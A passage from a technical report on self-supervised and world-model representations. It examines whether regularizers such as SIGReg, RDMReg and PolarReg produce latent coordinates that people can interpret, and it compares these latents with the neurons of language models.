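| Sample quality for couplings within the training range | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Sample quality with one coupling outside the range | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Sample quality with both couplings outside the range | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The intrinsic dimension measures how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with the search radius, so a curved sheet counts as two-dimensional no matter how many directions it bends in. Göbel and colleagues estimated it after reducing each latent to its five leading principal directions. For the last three rows, a decoder turned predicted latents back into network weights. The score is the effective sample size of the resulting network, where 1 is perfect.

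With the penalty on, the latent seems to be a nearly two-dimensional sheet that curves through about 13 dimensions. Two factors provide only two uncorrelated linear coordinates, so an encoder that must produce 16 has to make the rest from non-linear functions of the couplings or from irrelevant details of the weights. With the penalty off, the encoder can satisfy the variance floor with 16 mixtures of the same two directions. Two principal directions then account for 98.5% of the variance, so one flat plot shows almost the whole latent space. A quantity that indicates the theory's phase varies smoothly across that plot, although the model was not trained on it.

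Decorrelation therefore made this latent harder to view as a whole. The experiment provides less evidence about single coordinates, because Göbel and colleagues did not score them. If the 16 coordinates were random mixtures of two equally strong factors, the one closest to a given factor would typically be within about 5 degrees of it and would explain 99% of it by chance. With ten factors, the closest coordinate would explain only about 40%.

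Some aspects of the experiment favour the version without the penalty. The second encoder receives the true factors as input, which a world model's encoder never does. Göbel and colleagues also discarded the runs that collapsed to roughly a single coupling direction. The variance floor does not prevent this failure, as the batch called Line showed, and they could recognise it because they knew there were two couplings. The gap in sample quality also depends on the data. The table's results come from networks descended from two separately initialised models. When all the networks descended from one model, the two versions were almost equal within the training range (0.976 and 0.973), though the version without the penalty still did better with both couplings outside it (0.51 and 0.32).

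### What can break the symmetry

Changing the regularizer's target is not enough by itself to recover the factors. A target that makes every coordinate independent and uniform between 0 and 1 has preferred axes, because a rotated cube no longer fits the original cube. But if the factors are Gaussian and change equally fast, an encoder can rotate them and then squash each rotated coordinate into a uniform one. The result matches the target exactly, and the distance between views is the same as for an encoder that squashed the true factors. An encoder can be expected to recover the factors only if something about the data distinguishes them from their mixtures and the loss depends on that difference.

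Non-Gaussian factors provide such a difference. Two independent factors, each uniform with variance 1, fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. In the diamond, an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other to be near zero, although their covariance is still zero. This dependence appears in the covariance between the squared coordinates, which is 0 for the original square and −0.6 for the diamond. If the factors were Gaussian instead, this covariance would be 0 at every rotation.

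A covariance penalty can detect this dependence if it is applied after a non-linear projector. *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations* (2022) shows that applying variance and covariance penalties to a projector's output pushes its input features towards pairwise independence, a stronger condition than decorrelation. If those features are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian factors, pairwise independence forces each feature to match a single factor, up to scale.

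This is an exception to the rule that decorrelation does not fix the basis, but it depends on the projector. Wide projectors with random, fixed weights enforce independence well, while trained ones do so less reliably. A projector trained only on the two penalties can satisfy them while the features remain dependent. The exception does not apply to LeWorldModel, because its regularizer acts directly on the latent that the planner uses.

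Zheng and colleagues' method, DSReg, works even for Gaussian factors because it uses which observed variables each factor affects. If position affects one set of variables and colour another, each 45-degree mixture of the two affects both sets. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation of the trained latent that leaves the fewest dependencies between coordinates and observed variables. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every factor, up to sign and order, if the latent is already a rotated copy of the factors, no two factors affect exactly the same set of variables, and the factors' effects on a variable do not systematically cancel.

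Distinct footprints may be hard to find in raw pixels. For example, if a block can be anywhere in the frame, its horizontal and vertical positions affect the same pixels, so footprints alone cannot separate the two positions.

Hua and colleagues instead use matched pairs, such as the same robot scene under different cameras and lighting, and require one block of coordinates to stay the same within each pair. If the pairs together vary the changing factors in every direction, that block contains only the shared factors and the other block contains only the changing ones. But if camera angle and lighting always change together in a fixed proportion, some combination of them never varies and can end up in the block meant for the scene. Even when the blocks separate correctly, the coordinates within each one may still be arbitrary mixtures of its factors.

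Actions that vary enough can separate individual factors, as in A-JEPA. Rectified targets, covered in the next section, combine a non-Gaussian shape with a non-linearity on each coordinate.

### Why neurons in language models are different

Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, gives a much more optimistic view of reading single units in language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

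*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still have different uses in different contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

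These results are consistent with the rotation argument because they concern neurons rather than latent coordinates. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a hidden unit in one of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, with its activation measured after a non-linear function. This function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons preferred axes. For example, ReLU, the simplest such function, turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate the values clockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (0, 0). The rotation has changed the computation, and in general no later linear layer can undo this change.

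The latent of a joint-embedding model usually comes out of one linear layer and goes into another, so the two layers can absorb a rotation of the latent. In this respect, the latent is more like a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that each block reads from and adds to, than like its MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes a similar distinction, arguing that well-trained models at full capacity compress extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons.

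Neurons also activate more sparsely than Gaussian coordinates do. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A neuron's rare, strong activations give a person something specific to examine. In a latent that matches SIGReg's target, every direction has the same bell-shaped distribution, so no direction stands out as a candidate for inspection.

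Researchers still disagree about how few neurons a model needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So even when individual neurons are readable, an explanation can involve too many of them for anyone to follow.

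Readable neurons do not replace probes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that individual neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A transformer-based joint-embedding encoder also has neurons of this kind, and they may be more promising to inspect than the coordinates of its latent. The evidence so far comes from language models and, in Cammarata's case, image classifiers, so it does not show how readable the neurons of a small world model would be.

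## What changes when the regularizer asks for sparse, non-negative features?

A regularizer with a sparse, non-negative target makes many feature coordinates exactly zero, and accuracy drops little until only a few per cent of coordinates remain active. Which coordinates are active can also vary with the image class or the physical regime, such as which force is acting on an agent. But experiments so far have not shown that people can identify what individual coordinates represent.

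A Gaussian target rules out sparsity, and even values close to zero are rare. If a 192-coordinate latent matches the target, about 177 coordinates are more than 0.1 from zero in a typical frame, and roughly half of those are negative.

### Contrastive learning without negative values

*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) made SimCLR's features sparse by adding a ReLU to the end of its projector, so no output can be negative. SimCLR raises the inner product between two views of the same image and lowers it between different images. With features that can be negative, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an inner product of zero even though both coordinates are active in both vectors, because the two contributions cancel. Non-negative contributions cannot cancel, so the inner product of two images is zero only if they share no active coordinate. Training therefore pushes unrelated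 images onto different coordinates.

On CIFAR-10, about 90% of the coordinates were zero for each image. In a comparison that used a related contrastive loss, the ReLU set 69.65% of entries to zero, while a penalty on the sum of absolute values left only 0.03% at zero. However, with a ReLU, a coordinate that is zero for every image gets no gradient and cannot recover. In one example, 86 of 512 coordinates were never active. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem on small images by training with the gradient of a smoother function, while keeping the ReLU's exact zeros in the output.

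Non-negativity also breaks the rotation symmetry described in the previous section. If one image has features (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), any rotation or reflection gives one of them a negative entry, unless it only swaps the axes. Wang and colleagues built a theorem on this. It assumes that images belong to hidden classes, that two views of an image are like independent draws from one class, that there are as many coordinates as classes, and that every class has at least one image belonging to it alone. The best features are then unique up to the order of the coordinates, and the coordinate for class c is

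P(c | x) / √P(c)

The coordinate is the probability that image x belongs to the class, scaled by how common the class is. For a class that makes up a quarter of the data, it runs from 0 to 2.

The assumption about views is strong. Two crops of one photograph of a dog are far more alike than photographs of two different dogs. Wang and colleagues reply that the hidden classes can be much finer than "dog", down to single images. But if every image is its own class, the theorem requires a coordinate for every image. The theorem is also about categories, whereas someone auditing a robot mostly wants continuous factors such as positions.

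The theorem's prediction held in a test with ten known classes. Wang and colleagues paired random images from the same CIFAR-10 category instead of two crops of one image, and most of the activation fell on ten coordinates.

Their evidence that the features are readable comes mainly from class labels. For each coordinate, they took all the images that activate it and computed the share belonging to the most common class. This share was much higher with the ReLU than without. The measure includes weak activations, which looking at only the top few images would miss. But a coordinate that is non-zero for every image can hardly score above chance, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in sparsity between the models. Comparing each coordinate's top images avoids that problem. In the ordinary model, a single coordinate's top images mixed deer with aeroplanes, while in the non-negative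 model they mostly shared a class. However, these pictures show the most active coordinates, which may be the clearest ones.

Other measurements suggest the improvement is concentrated in a minority of coordinates. On ImageNet-100, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each coordinate carries that the others lack. The score, in hundredths, rose from 0.79 to 5.93 for the ten best coordinates, but the average over all 2,048 rose only from 0.47 to 0.48. Keeping only the 512 most active coordinates left a linear probe's accuracy at 68.9%, while keeping a random 512 lowered it to 64.3%.

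On dSprites, a set of simple shapes with known factors, the mutual information gap rose from 0.037 to 0.065. A perfect score is 1, so the coordinates were still far from separating position, size and orientation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the standard image alterations may not suit such simple pictures.

### A target that contains zeros

Non-negative contrastive learning gets its sparsity as a by-product of pushing images apart. Rectified LpJEPA, which Kuang and colleagues built from LeJEPA, sets the sparsity in advance. It matches the features to a distribution called the rectified generalized Gaussian. To draw one coordinate from it, take a random number with density proportional to

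exp(−|x − μ|ᵖ / (pσᵖ))

and replace it with zero if it is negative. With p = 2 the density before this step is a Gaussian, and with p = 1 it is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. All coordinates are independent. The network's features also pass through a ReLU, so they can contain exact zeros too.

A coordinate is active whenever the original number was positive. The expected share of active coordinates is therefore

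½ · [1 + sgn(μ) · P(1/p, |μ/σ|ᵖ/p)]

where P is the regularised lower incomplete gamma function. For p = 2, the whole expression is simply the probability that a standard normal variable falls below μ/σ. The share is 0.5 at μ = 0 for every p. At μ = −σ it is about 0.16 for p = 2 and 0.18 for p = 1. Moving μ further below zero makes the target sparser.

SIGReg cannot enforce this target in its usual form because it compares every one-dimensional projection with the same curve. That works for an isotropic Gaussian, whose projections are all standard Gaussians, but the projections of a rectified Gaussian depend on the direction. For example, in two dimensions with μ = 0, half of the values along the first axis are zero. Along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, a quarter are zero and the rest are positive. Along (1, −1)/√2, a quarter are also zero, but the rest are split evenly between positive and negative.

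One could in principle calculate a separate reference curve for each direction. Kuang and colleagues instead draw a fresh batch of samples from the target and compare two batches, which makes this a two-sample test:

1. Project the features and the target samples onto the same random direction.
2. Sort both lists of numbers.
3. Average the squared differences between numbers of the same rank.

Suppose three projected features are 0, 0.4 and 1.0, and three projected target samples are 0, 0 and 1.5. The squared differences are 0, 0.16 and 0.25. Their mean, about 0.14, is the loss for this direction. This is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two lists, and averaging it over directions gives the sliced version. Kuang and colleagues call this penalty RDMReg, for Rectified Distribution Matching Regularization, and use 8,192 directions per step. The sorting adds little time. A 100-epoch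 run on CIFAR-100 took 19.3 minutes with RDMReg, compared with 19.0 with SIGReg.

Both the features and the target distribution have to be rectified during training. When Kuang and colleagues matched rectified features to an ordinary Gaussian, accuracy fell substantially, as expected, since non-negative features cannot match a distribution that is half negative. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they trained dense features without rectification and applied a ReLU afterwards.

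Rectification creates preferred axes but, like the uniform target in the previous section, doesn't necessarily align them with the true factors. If the factors s are Gaussian and equally fast, then for any rotation Q, ReLU(Qs) matches a rectified Gaussian with μ = 0 just as well as ReLU(s) does.

Factors that take both signs are also hard to represent with non-negative features. A linear probe on ReLU(s) recovers a Gaussian factor s with an R² of only 0.73, because ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Two coordinates, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), would together recover s perfectly, but they are never active at the same time, so they cannot match the target distribution, in which all coordinates are independent.

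### What sparsity costs

The table shows linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-100 after 1,000 epochs with a ResNet-50. The expected shares come from the formula, with σ set so that the variance before rectification is 1.

| Training method | Encoder accuracy | Projector accuracy | Active share, expected | Active share, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 84.80% | 79.52% | 1 | 1 |
| Rectified, p = 2, μ = 1 | 85.08% | 80.54% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
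| Rectified, p = 2, μ = 0 | 85.08% | 80.00% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Rectified, p = 1, μ = 0 | 84.72% | 80.40% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Rectified, p = 2, μ = −2.5 | 82.02% | 67.82% | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Rectified, p = 1, μ = −3 | 82.72% | 71.88% | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Non-negative contrastive | 82.58% | 76.88% | not set | 0.009 |

Moderate sparsity barely affected accuracy. The moderately sparse models scored within a point of LeJEPA, and differences that small mean little because each row is a single training run. With 1% of entries active, encoder accuracy fell by about two points and projector accuracy by almost eight.

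The projector accuracy matters more here because the sparse code is the projector's output. At this layer, non-negative contrastive learning was more accurate than both of the very sparse rectified models and had fewer active entries. Matching a distribution gives more control over sparsity, but in this comparison it wasn't the best way to get an extremely sparse code.

In a larger set of runs on CIFAR-100, accuracy declined slowly as the share of zeros rose, and dropped sharply only beyond about 95%. The accuracy of a vision transformer on ImageNet-100 declined more steadily. With p = 1, its projector accuracy was 67.2% when 77% of entries were active, 63.7% at 12%, 60.7% at 5% and 57.5% at 2%.

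The projector has 2,048 outputs, so when 73% are active, each image has about 1,500 non-zero values, too many for a person to inspect one by one. When 1% are active, each image has about 20, which a person could inspect, but codes this sparse lose accuracy.

Kuang and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates depend on each other in ways that a covariance matrix doesn't capture. They used the normalised Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which compares two coordinates at a time. It is based on how similar every pair of images is on each coordinate, and measures how closely the two sets of similarities agree. Independent coordinates score 0 and identical ones score 1.

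Rectified LpJEPA had lower average pairwise dependence between features than VICReg, with or without a ReLU added to VICReg. Contrastive methods, including ordinary SimCLR, also had low dependence, so low dependence does not require sparsity. Features with low dependence are also not necessarily meaningful, since the rotated Gaussian factors in the previous section are independent but still mix all the original factors.

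### Why more coordinates are active than the formula predicts

The measured shares follow the formula's trend as μ changes, but they can be well above its values. At μ = 0, the formula gives 0.50, while the measured shares were 0.69 and 0.73. With the vision transformer at μ = −0.5, the formula gives 0.25 and the measured share was 0.55. Kuang and colleagues describe the measured sparsity as closely tracking the formula and do not explain the difference.

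The likely explanation is that the loss compares the sizes of numbers, so a value of 0.01 is almost as good as an exact zero. Random directions also make exact zeros harder to detect. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions spreads its weight over all coordinates, and even the largest weight is usually below 0.1. A sum of so many small, independent contributions is close to a bell curve whatever the distribution of each one, so the spike at zero barely affects the comparison.

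Means and variances do survive the projection. That would explain why the other sparsity measure, the ratio based on sums of absolute values and squares, came out close to the target. For non-negative features with equal means and variances, this ratio is approximately

mean² / (mean² + variance)

which does not depend directly on how many entries are zero. At μ = 0, the target's ratio is 0.32 for p = 2 and 0.25 for p = 1, and the measured ratios were 0.34 and 0.27. A network can reach these values with too many active coordinates if a lot of them are small. Heavy tails show up better in the projections, which may be why the share on CIFAR-100 moved towards 0.5 as p fell, from 0.74 at p = 2 to 0.65 at p = 1 and 0.57 at p = 0.5.

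Random directions can also miss other mismatches. In 100-epoch runs on the full ImageNet, Rectified LpJEPA reached an encoder accuracy of 57.95%, against 60.52% for VICReg. Adding directions along which the features vary most or least (eigenvectors of their covariance) raised Rectified LpJEPA's accuracy to 60.63%. A useful check for anyone interpreting which coordinates are active is whether the result changes when very small values count as zero.

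### A sparse latent for planning

LpWM applies RDMReg to world models. Kuang and colleagues add a ReLU to the latent of a model like LeWorldModel and match the latent's distribution to a rectified Laplace distribution with μ = 0. As in LeWorldModel, the predictor and planner use the regularized latent directly.

Their motivation is an extreme case in which the possible states are divided into N cells and each cell has its own coordinate, which is 1 when the state lies in that cell and 0 otherwise. Each action then moves every cell to some other cell. A matrix of zeros and ones can describe that move exactly, so the latent dynamics are linear however complicated the real dynamics are. If the true dynamics stretch distances between states by at most a factor L, and no state is further than ε from the centre of its cell, the one-step prediction is off by at most (L + 1)ε.

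This requires too many cells to be practical. For a state of two numbers between 0 and 1, a grid of 400 cells gives ε ≈ 0.035. The same precision for four numbers takes 640,000 cells. Kuang and colleagues treat ordinary sparse codes, with many active coordinates, as a practical compromise. The proof doesn't cover these codes, so experiments would have to test whether they simplify the dynamics.

They tested it by training sparse and dense models with predictors of different sizes. The dense models had a Gaussian target, with the same sliced Wasserstein loss in place of SIGReg's statistic. In a simple navigation task with a wall, a linear predictor came close to 100% success with either kind of latent. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target pose, the size of the predictor mattered:

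| Predictor | Parameters (latent size 384) | Gain in success rate from sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Six-block transformer | 25.8 million | little difference |
| One-block transformer | 5.6 million | little difference |
| State-dependent linear map, then a non-linear layer | 0.81 million | 36 to 45 points |
| Fixed linear map, then a non-linear layer | 0.74 million | 24 to 57 points |
| Linear map of the last three frames | 0.59 million | 11 to 23 points |
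| Linear map of the last frame | 0.30 million | both fail |

Sparse latents helped predictors of intermediate size. They also helped the six-block transformer when compared with dense latents trained with VICReg. Kuang and colleagues suggest that VICReg does worse because constraining variances and covariances leaves too much of the distribution unconstrained.

The size of the gains is uncertain for two reasons. Each configuration had only one training run, although three planning runs tested it. The sparse model's predictor also ends in a ReLU, while the dense model's does not. In the row for three frames, the dense model's predictor is therefore linear while the sparse model's has a non-linear output, and that alone could account for some of the difference. If the gains hold up, they could also help with interpretation, because a predictor with one non-linear layer and under a million parameters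 is much easier to study than a large transformer.

### Active coordinates and zones of a room

Kuang and colleagues designed their main test of interpretability around Piecewise, an environment whose structure is known. An agent moves through an open room divided into four or nine zones, each of which adds its own constant push to the agent's movement. They expected the support, meaning the set of active coordinates, to encode the zone, and the sizes of the active values to encode the agent's position within it.

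They placed the agent at 400 positions and compared supports with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of coordinates active at both positions by the number active at either. For example, the supports {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share two of four coordinates, so they score 0.5. Overlap with the support at a reference position was high throughout that position's zone and dropped sharply at the zone's boundaries. This also happened when the images showed no trace of the zones, so the model must have learned them from how the agent moves. A linear probe on the support alone identified the zone with 94–99% accuracy, matching a probe on the full latent. Probes recovered the agent's position better from the magnitudes than from the support.

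The probe's accuracy is only limited evidence that the features reflect the zones. The zone depends only on the agent's position, and each coordinate's ReLU divides the room into a part where the coordinate is active and a part where it is zero. A linear probe could usually identify which quarter of the room the agent is in from 192 such divisions, even if they were arbitrary. The sharp drop in overlap at the boundaries is better evidence, because arbitrary divisions would make the overlap fade gradually with distance.

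The sparse model also planned better in this environment, even with a six-block transformer as its predictor. With four zones, random goals and replanning after every step of the plan, it succeeded in 84.7% of trials, compared with 65.3% for the dense model. With nine zones, the gap narrowed as the success rates fell to 58.7% and 50.0%. When the goals came from the evaluation recordings, both models succeeded almost every time.

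### Arm motion or contact?

The clean division between support and magnitude did not hold for a robot arm. In the cube task, the natural change of regime is contact, when the gripper stops moving freely and starts to move the cube. Kuang and colleagues measured the change in support between consecutive frames as 1 minus the Jaccard index, and correlated it with three physical signals. Without further constraints, the support changed mostly when the gripper moved, and its changes were almost uncorrelated with contact.

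They then added a temporal penalty, which discourages the support from changing between neighbouring frames. The Jaccard index has no useful gradient, so the penalty is 1 minus a smooth version of it:

Σᵢ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σᵢ max(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where x and y are the latents of two successive frames. Strengthening the penalty changed what the support tracked:

| Correlation of support changes with | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
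|---|---|---|
| Gripper motion | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Cube motion | 0.21 or 0.26 (Kuang and colleagues give both) | 0.80 |
| Contact | 0.05 | 0.61 |

RDMReg constrains the distribution of latents at each time step separately, so it does not influence when the support (the set of active features) changes. Without the penalty on these changes, the support follows whatever varies fastest. The penalty discourages frequent changes, and those that remain coincide more often with rarer events. The successes in the last two rows are not independent, because the cube mostly moves when the gripper is touching it.

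The smooth index also depends on magnitudes. For the latents (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) it is 2/3, even though their supports are identical. The penalty therefore slows all changes in the latent, including changes in magnitude, which encoded position in Piecewise. Planning success did not fall, but the goals were only 25 simulation steps away, and Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

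Both versions of the model are sparse and plan equally well on this task, but a sudden change in the support means that the arm moved in one version and that something touched the cube in the other. This is a problem for an auditor, because only a comparison with the simulator's records revealed which meaning applied.

### Can people name the coordinates?

None of these experiments had people describe single coordinates or used a language model to write and test such descriptions. The zone and contact results concern the whole pattern of active coordinates. A probe can identify a zone from 192 on-off values even if no single value corresponds to a zone.

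The appendices of *Rectified LpJEPA* contain two qualitative checks, which also use the whole feature vector. In the first, Kuang and colleagues retrieved the images most similar to a given one. For a photograph of a tabby cat lying on a laptop, a very sparse model (μ = −2) returned mostly cats, and an even sparser one (μ = −3) returned mostly laptops. When they cropped the photograph to the cat, the sparser model returned cats too, so it could still represent them. In the second check, heat maps of the regions that most affected the length of the feature vector were consistent with the retrieval results. These examples show that a very sparse code can emphasize one of several objects in a scene, but they don't show which coordinates represent a cat.

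They also found that the share of active coordinates varies between datasets, and that on the training dataset, sparsity differs between images the model classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. An auditor could use sparsity as a rough warning of unfamiliar input without knowing what any coordinate means.

Wang and colleagues' class labels are still the closest thing to a test of individual coordinates, and they cover only categories of photographs. Piecewise would be an easy place to test coordinates further. Mapping the positions where each of the 192 coordinates is active would show whether it covers one zone, several zones or an arbitrary patch of the room.

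## Do trained networks reach the geometry their regularizer asks for?

Trained networks often fall well short of the geometry their regularizer targets. The rectified features in the previous section had more active coordinates than their target, and features trained toward a Gaussian also miss theirs. Das and Chaudhari trained an encoder with SIGReg on Tiny-ImageNet-200, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, and computed the participation ratio of its 64-dimensional embeddings for 10,000 validation images. A sample of that size from an isotropic Gaussian would have a participation ratio of almost 64. The embeddings had a ratio of 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200.

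SIGReg may be too weak to detect empty dimensions, or the rest of the loss may pull the embeddings away from the Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari found evidence of both.

### A low penalty with empty dimensions

To test SIGReg on its own, Das and Chaudhari confined batches of 256 points to a random 48-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, then minimized SIGReg by gradient descent, keeping the points in that subspace. They also scored 1,000 batches drawn from an isotropic Gaussian and set the rejection threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. The test accepted every 48-dimensional batch, and these batches scored lower than all the Gaussian ones. It also accepted 90% of batches confined to 32 dimensions.

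The explanation starts with the variance of the embeddings along each random direction that SIGReg tests, called a slice. Suppose r of d dimensions share all the variance equally, and the total variance is d. The variance along a slice is then 1 on average, but it differs between slices, with a spread (itself a variance) of

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

In a batch of N points from a real Gaussian, the measured variance along a slice also differs from 1 by chance, with a mean squared deviation of about 2/N. For d = 64 and r = 48, the empty dimensions contribute 0.0101. Chance contributes nearly as much in a batch of 256 (0.0078), but only 0.0020 in a batch of 1,024.

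This comparison doesn't fully explain the result for 32 dimensions, where the spread is 0.0303, almost four times the chance level. The rest comes from the optimisation. A real Gaussian batch has an expected Epps-Pulley statistic of about 1.06 (with the factor N included and the weight exp(−t²/2)), all of it due to sampling noise. Gradient descent can arrange the points more regularly than random sampling would. If it makes every projection Gaussian except for its variance, Das and Chaudhari's expansion gives a statistic of about 0.12 × N × the spread between slices. These estimates agree with their test results:

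| Dimensions filled | Batch size | Spread between slices | Estimated statistic | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 64 | 256 | 0.0101 | 0.31 | accepts all |
| 32 of 64 | 256 | 0.0303 | 0.94 | accepts 90% |
| 64 of 256 | 256 | 0.0233 | 0.72 | accepts |
| 48 of 64 | 1,024 | 0.0101 | 1.25 | rejects |
| All (real Gaussian) | any | 0 | 1.06 | accepts 95% |

Adding slices does not help, because every slice uses the same points. It makes the average over slices more precise but leaves its expected value and the batch's sampling noise unchanged. Larger batches reduce that noise relative to the effect of empty dimensions.

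SIGReg can do better in training than in this test, because the encoder gets a new batch at every step and cannot arrange the points of each one separately. Empty dimensions also push the gradient the same way in every batch, while sampling noise varies. In Klindt and colleagues' simulations, SIGReg recovered 2,048 factors with batches of only 256. So SIGReg can help embeddings fill their space, even though a low SIGReg value is weak evidence that they do.

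Researchers often infer more from the penalty than it shows. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) states that SIGReg guarantees a covariance matrix with no zero eigenvalues, which is true only if the embeddings match the Gaussian exactly. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) argues that a vanishing penalty implies an isotropic Gaussian, but it sensibly tracks the embeddings' effective rank as well. Maes and colleagues take an early drop in SIGReg, followed by a plateau, as a sign that LeWorldModel's latents quickly approach the Gaussian. Their batches hold 128 sequences and their latents have 192 dimensions, so a batch cannot span the space at any one time step. By the estimate above, a batch spread evenly over only about 25 dimensions could score as low as one drawn from a real Gaussian.

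*Drive vs. Decay* (2026) adds SIGReg to I-JEPA, an image model that already has a slowly averaged teacher. During training, the SIGReg penalty fell thirtyfold, from 0.033 to 0.0011, while the effective rank rose only from 107 to 186.

### Treating length and direction separately

Das and Chaudhari's alternative relies on the standard fact that a vector follows an isotropic Gaussian if and only if its length follows the chi distribution, its direction is uniform over the sphere, and the two are independent. In d dimensions, these lengths cluster tightly around √d, so with 256 dimensions nearly all lie between 14 and 18.

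They penalise the lengths by sorting them and comparing each with the matching quantile of the chi distribution. For directions, they do the same with the inner products between pairs of images, whose distribution is also known when the directions are uniform. This detects empty dimensions much better than SIGReg. For 256 uniform directions in 64 dimensions, the average squared inner product is 0.0156, with a standard deviation of 0.0001. If the directions lie in a 48-dimensional subspace, the average is at least 0.0170, however they are arranged.

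On Tiny-ImageNet-200, the participation ratio with these two penalties was 49 to 53 from epoch 40 onwards. A more sensitive regularizer can therefore close part of the gap to 64.

### Why ambiguous images get short embeddings

The other cause of the gap is the alignment term, which pulls the views of an image together. Suppose all views of image i have embeddings of the same length ρᵢ, and let Dᵢ measure how much their directions disagree. The alignment term is then proportional to

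Σᵢ ρᵢ² Dᵢ

Suppose a clear photograph has D = 0.1 and an ambiguous one has D = 0.4. If the clear image's embedding has length 15 and the ambiguous image's has length 17, the sum is 17² × 0.4 + 15² × 0.1 = 138.1. Swapping the lengths lowers it to 118.9. The swap changes neither the set of lengths nor the set of directions, so penalties on those two distributions cannot prevent it.

Views of the same image disagree more when the image lies between two categories, so disagreement depends on the embedding's direction, and length comes to depend on direction too. In an isotropic Gaussian, length is independent of direction. Das and Chaudhari found that embeddings were shorter the further they pointed from their category's average, both in encoders trained with SIGReg and in their own.

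They also measured the dependence between lengths and directions in the ImageNet-100 models whose accuracies we gave when discussing their objection that isotropy helps only in the worst case. They divided a kernel statistic by its standard deviation under random reassignment of lengths to images, so independent lengths and directions would score close to 0.

| Regularizer | Linear-probe accuracy | Dependence of length and direction |
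|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Penalties on lengths, directions and dependence | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Penalties on lengths and directions only | 81.00% | 114.7 |

SIGReg's embeddings were far from independent, and the most accurate model had the strongest dependence. Covariance-based measures would largely miss this dependence. Das and Chaudhari prove that in 256 dimensions, if lengths are chi-distributed and directions are uniform, all eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix lie between 0.88 and 1.12, however strongly length depends on direction.

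PolarReg, their final regularizer, leaves out the independence requirement and replaces the two penalties with a target for each embedding. Each step works as follows:

1. Compare each embedding's length with its chi quantile and set a target length past that quantile, at three times the gap. The overshoot offsets the alignment term, which shrinks embeddings.
2. Rotate each image's average direction so that the inner products move towards their target distribution.
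3. Combine the new length and direction into a target vector, hold it fixed, and penalise the squared distance to it.

Das and Chaudhari used the same two step sizes in all their main experiments. PolarReg reached 82.42% on ImageNet-100. On the full ImageNet, with a mid-sized vision transformer, it reached 75.5% after 100 epochs, compared with 72.1% for LeJEPA. After 400 epochs it reached 76.7%, below DINO's 78.2%.

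### Length as a confidence signal

If ambiguous images get short embeddings, length should indicate how reliable a classification is. Das and Chaudhari ranked the ImageNet validation images by embedding length under PolarReg. A linear probe correctly classified 76.7% of all the images and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest embeddings. Unlike most features in this report, length was interpreted without labels.

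Embedding length also helps to detect unfamiliar images. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a shorter embedding than a random ImageNet image, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.95 for retina scans, 0.82 for chest X-rays and 0.80 for galaxies. It was 0.99 for ImageNet photographs pixelated by averaging each 8 × 8 block of pixels, but 0.50 for photographs with slight blur or halved contrast, probably because training had made the encoder ignore such changes.

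In principle, the chi distribution gives the alarm threshold without any calibration data. But these scores only measure how well images are ranked, so they don't show whether that threshold would produce the expected rate of false alarms.

Earlier work found similar signals in models without a Gaussian target. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) studied SimCLR and SimSiam (Chen and He) in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. Both methods compare only the directions of embeddings, so each gradient step on an embedding is perpendicular to it and can only make it longer. Embeddings of typical inputs get more of these steps, so they tend to end up longer. In models trained on CIFAR-10, embeddings were slightly shorter for new CIFAR-10 images than for training images, and much shorter for images from CIFAR-100, which has different categories.

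The meaning of an embedding's length therefore depends on the training method. A world model doesn't compare augmented views, but its prediction error could similarly shorten the embeddings of hard-to-predict states. This is a guess, because Das and Chaudhari tested only image encoders.

### VICReg's lengths and its variance floor

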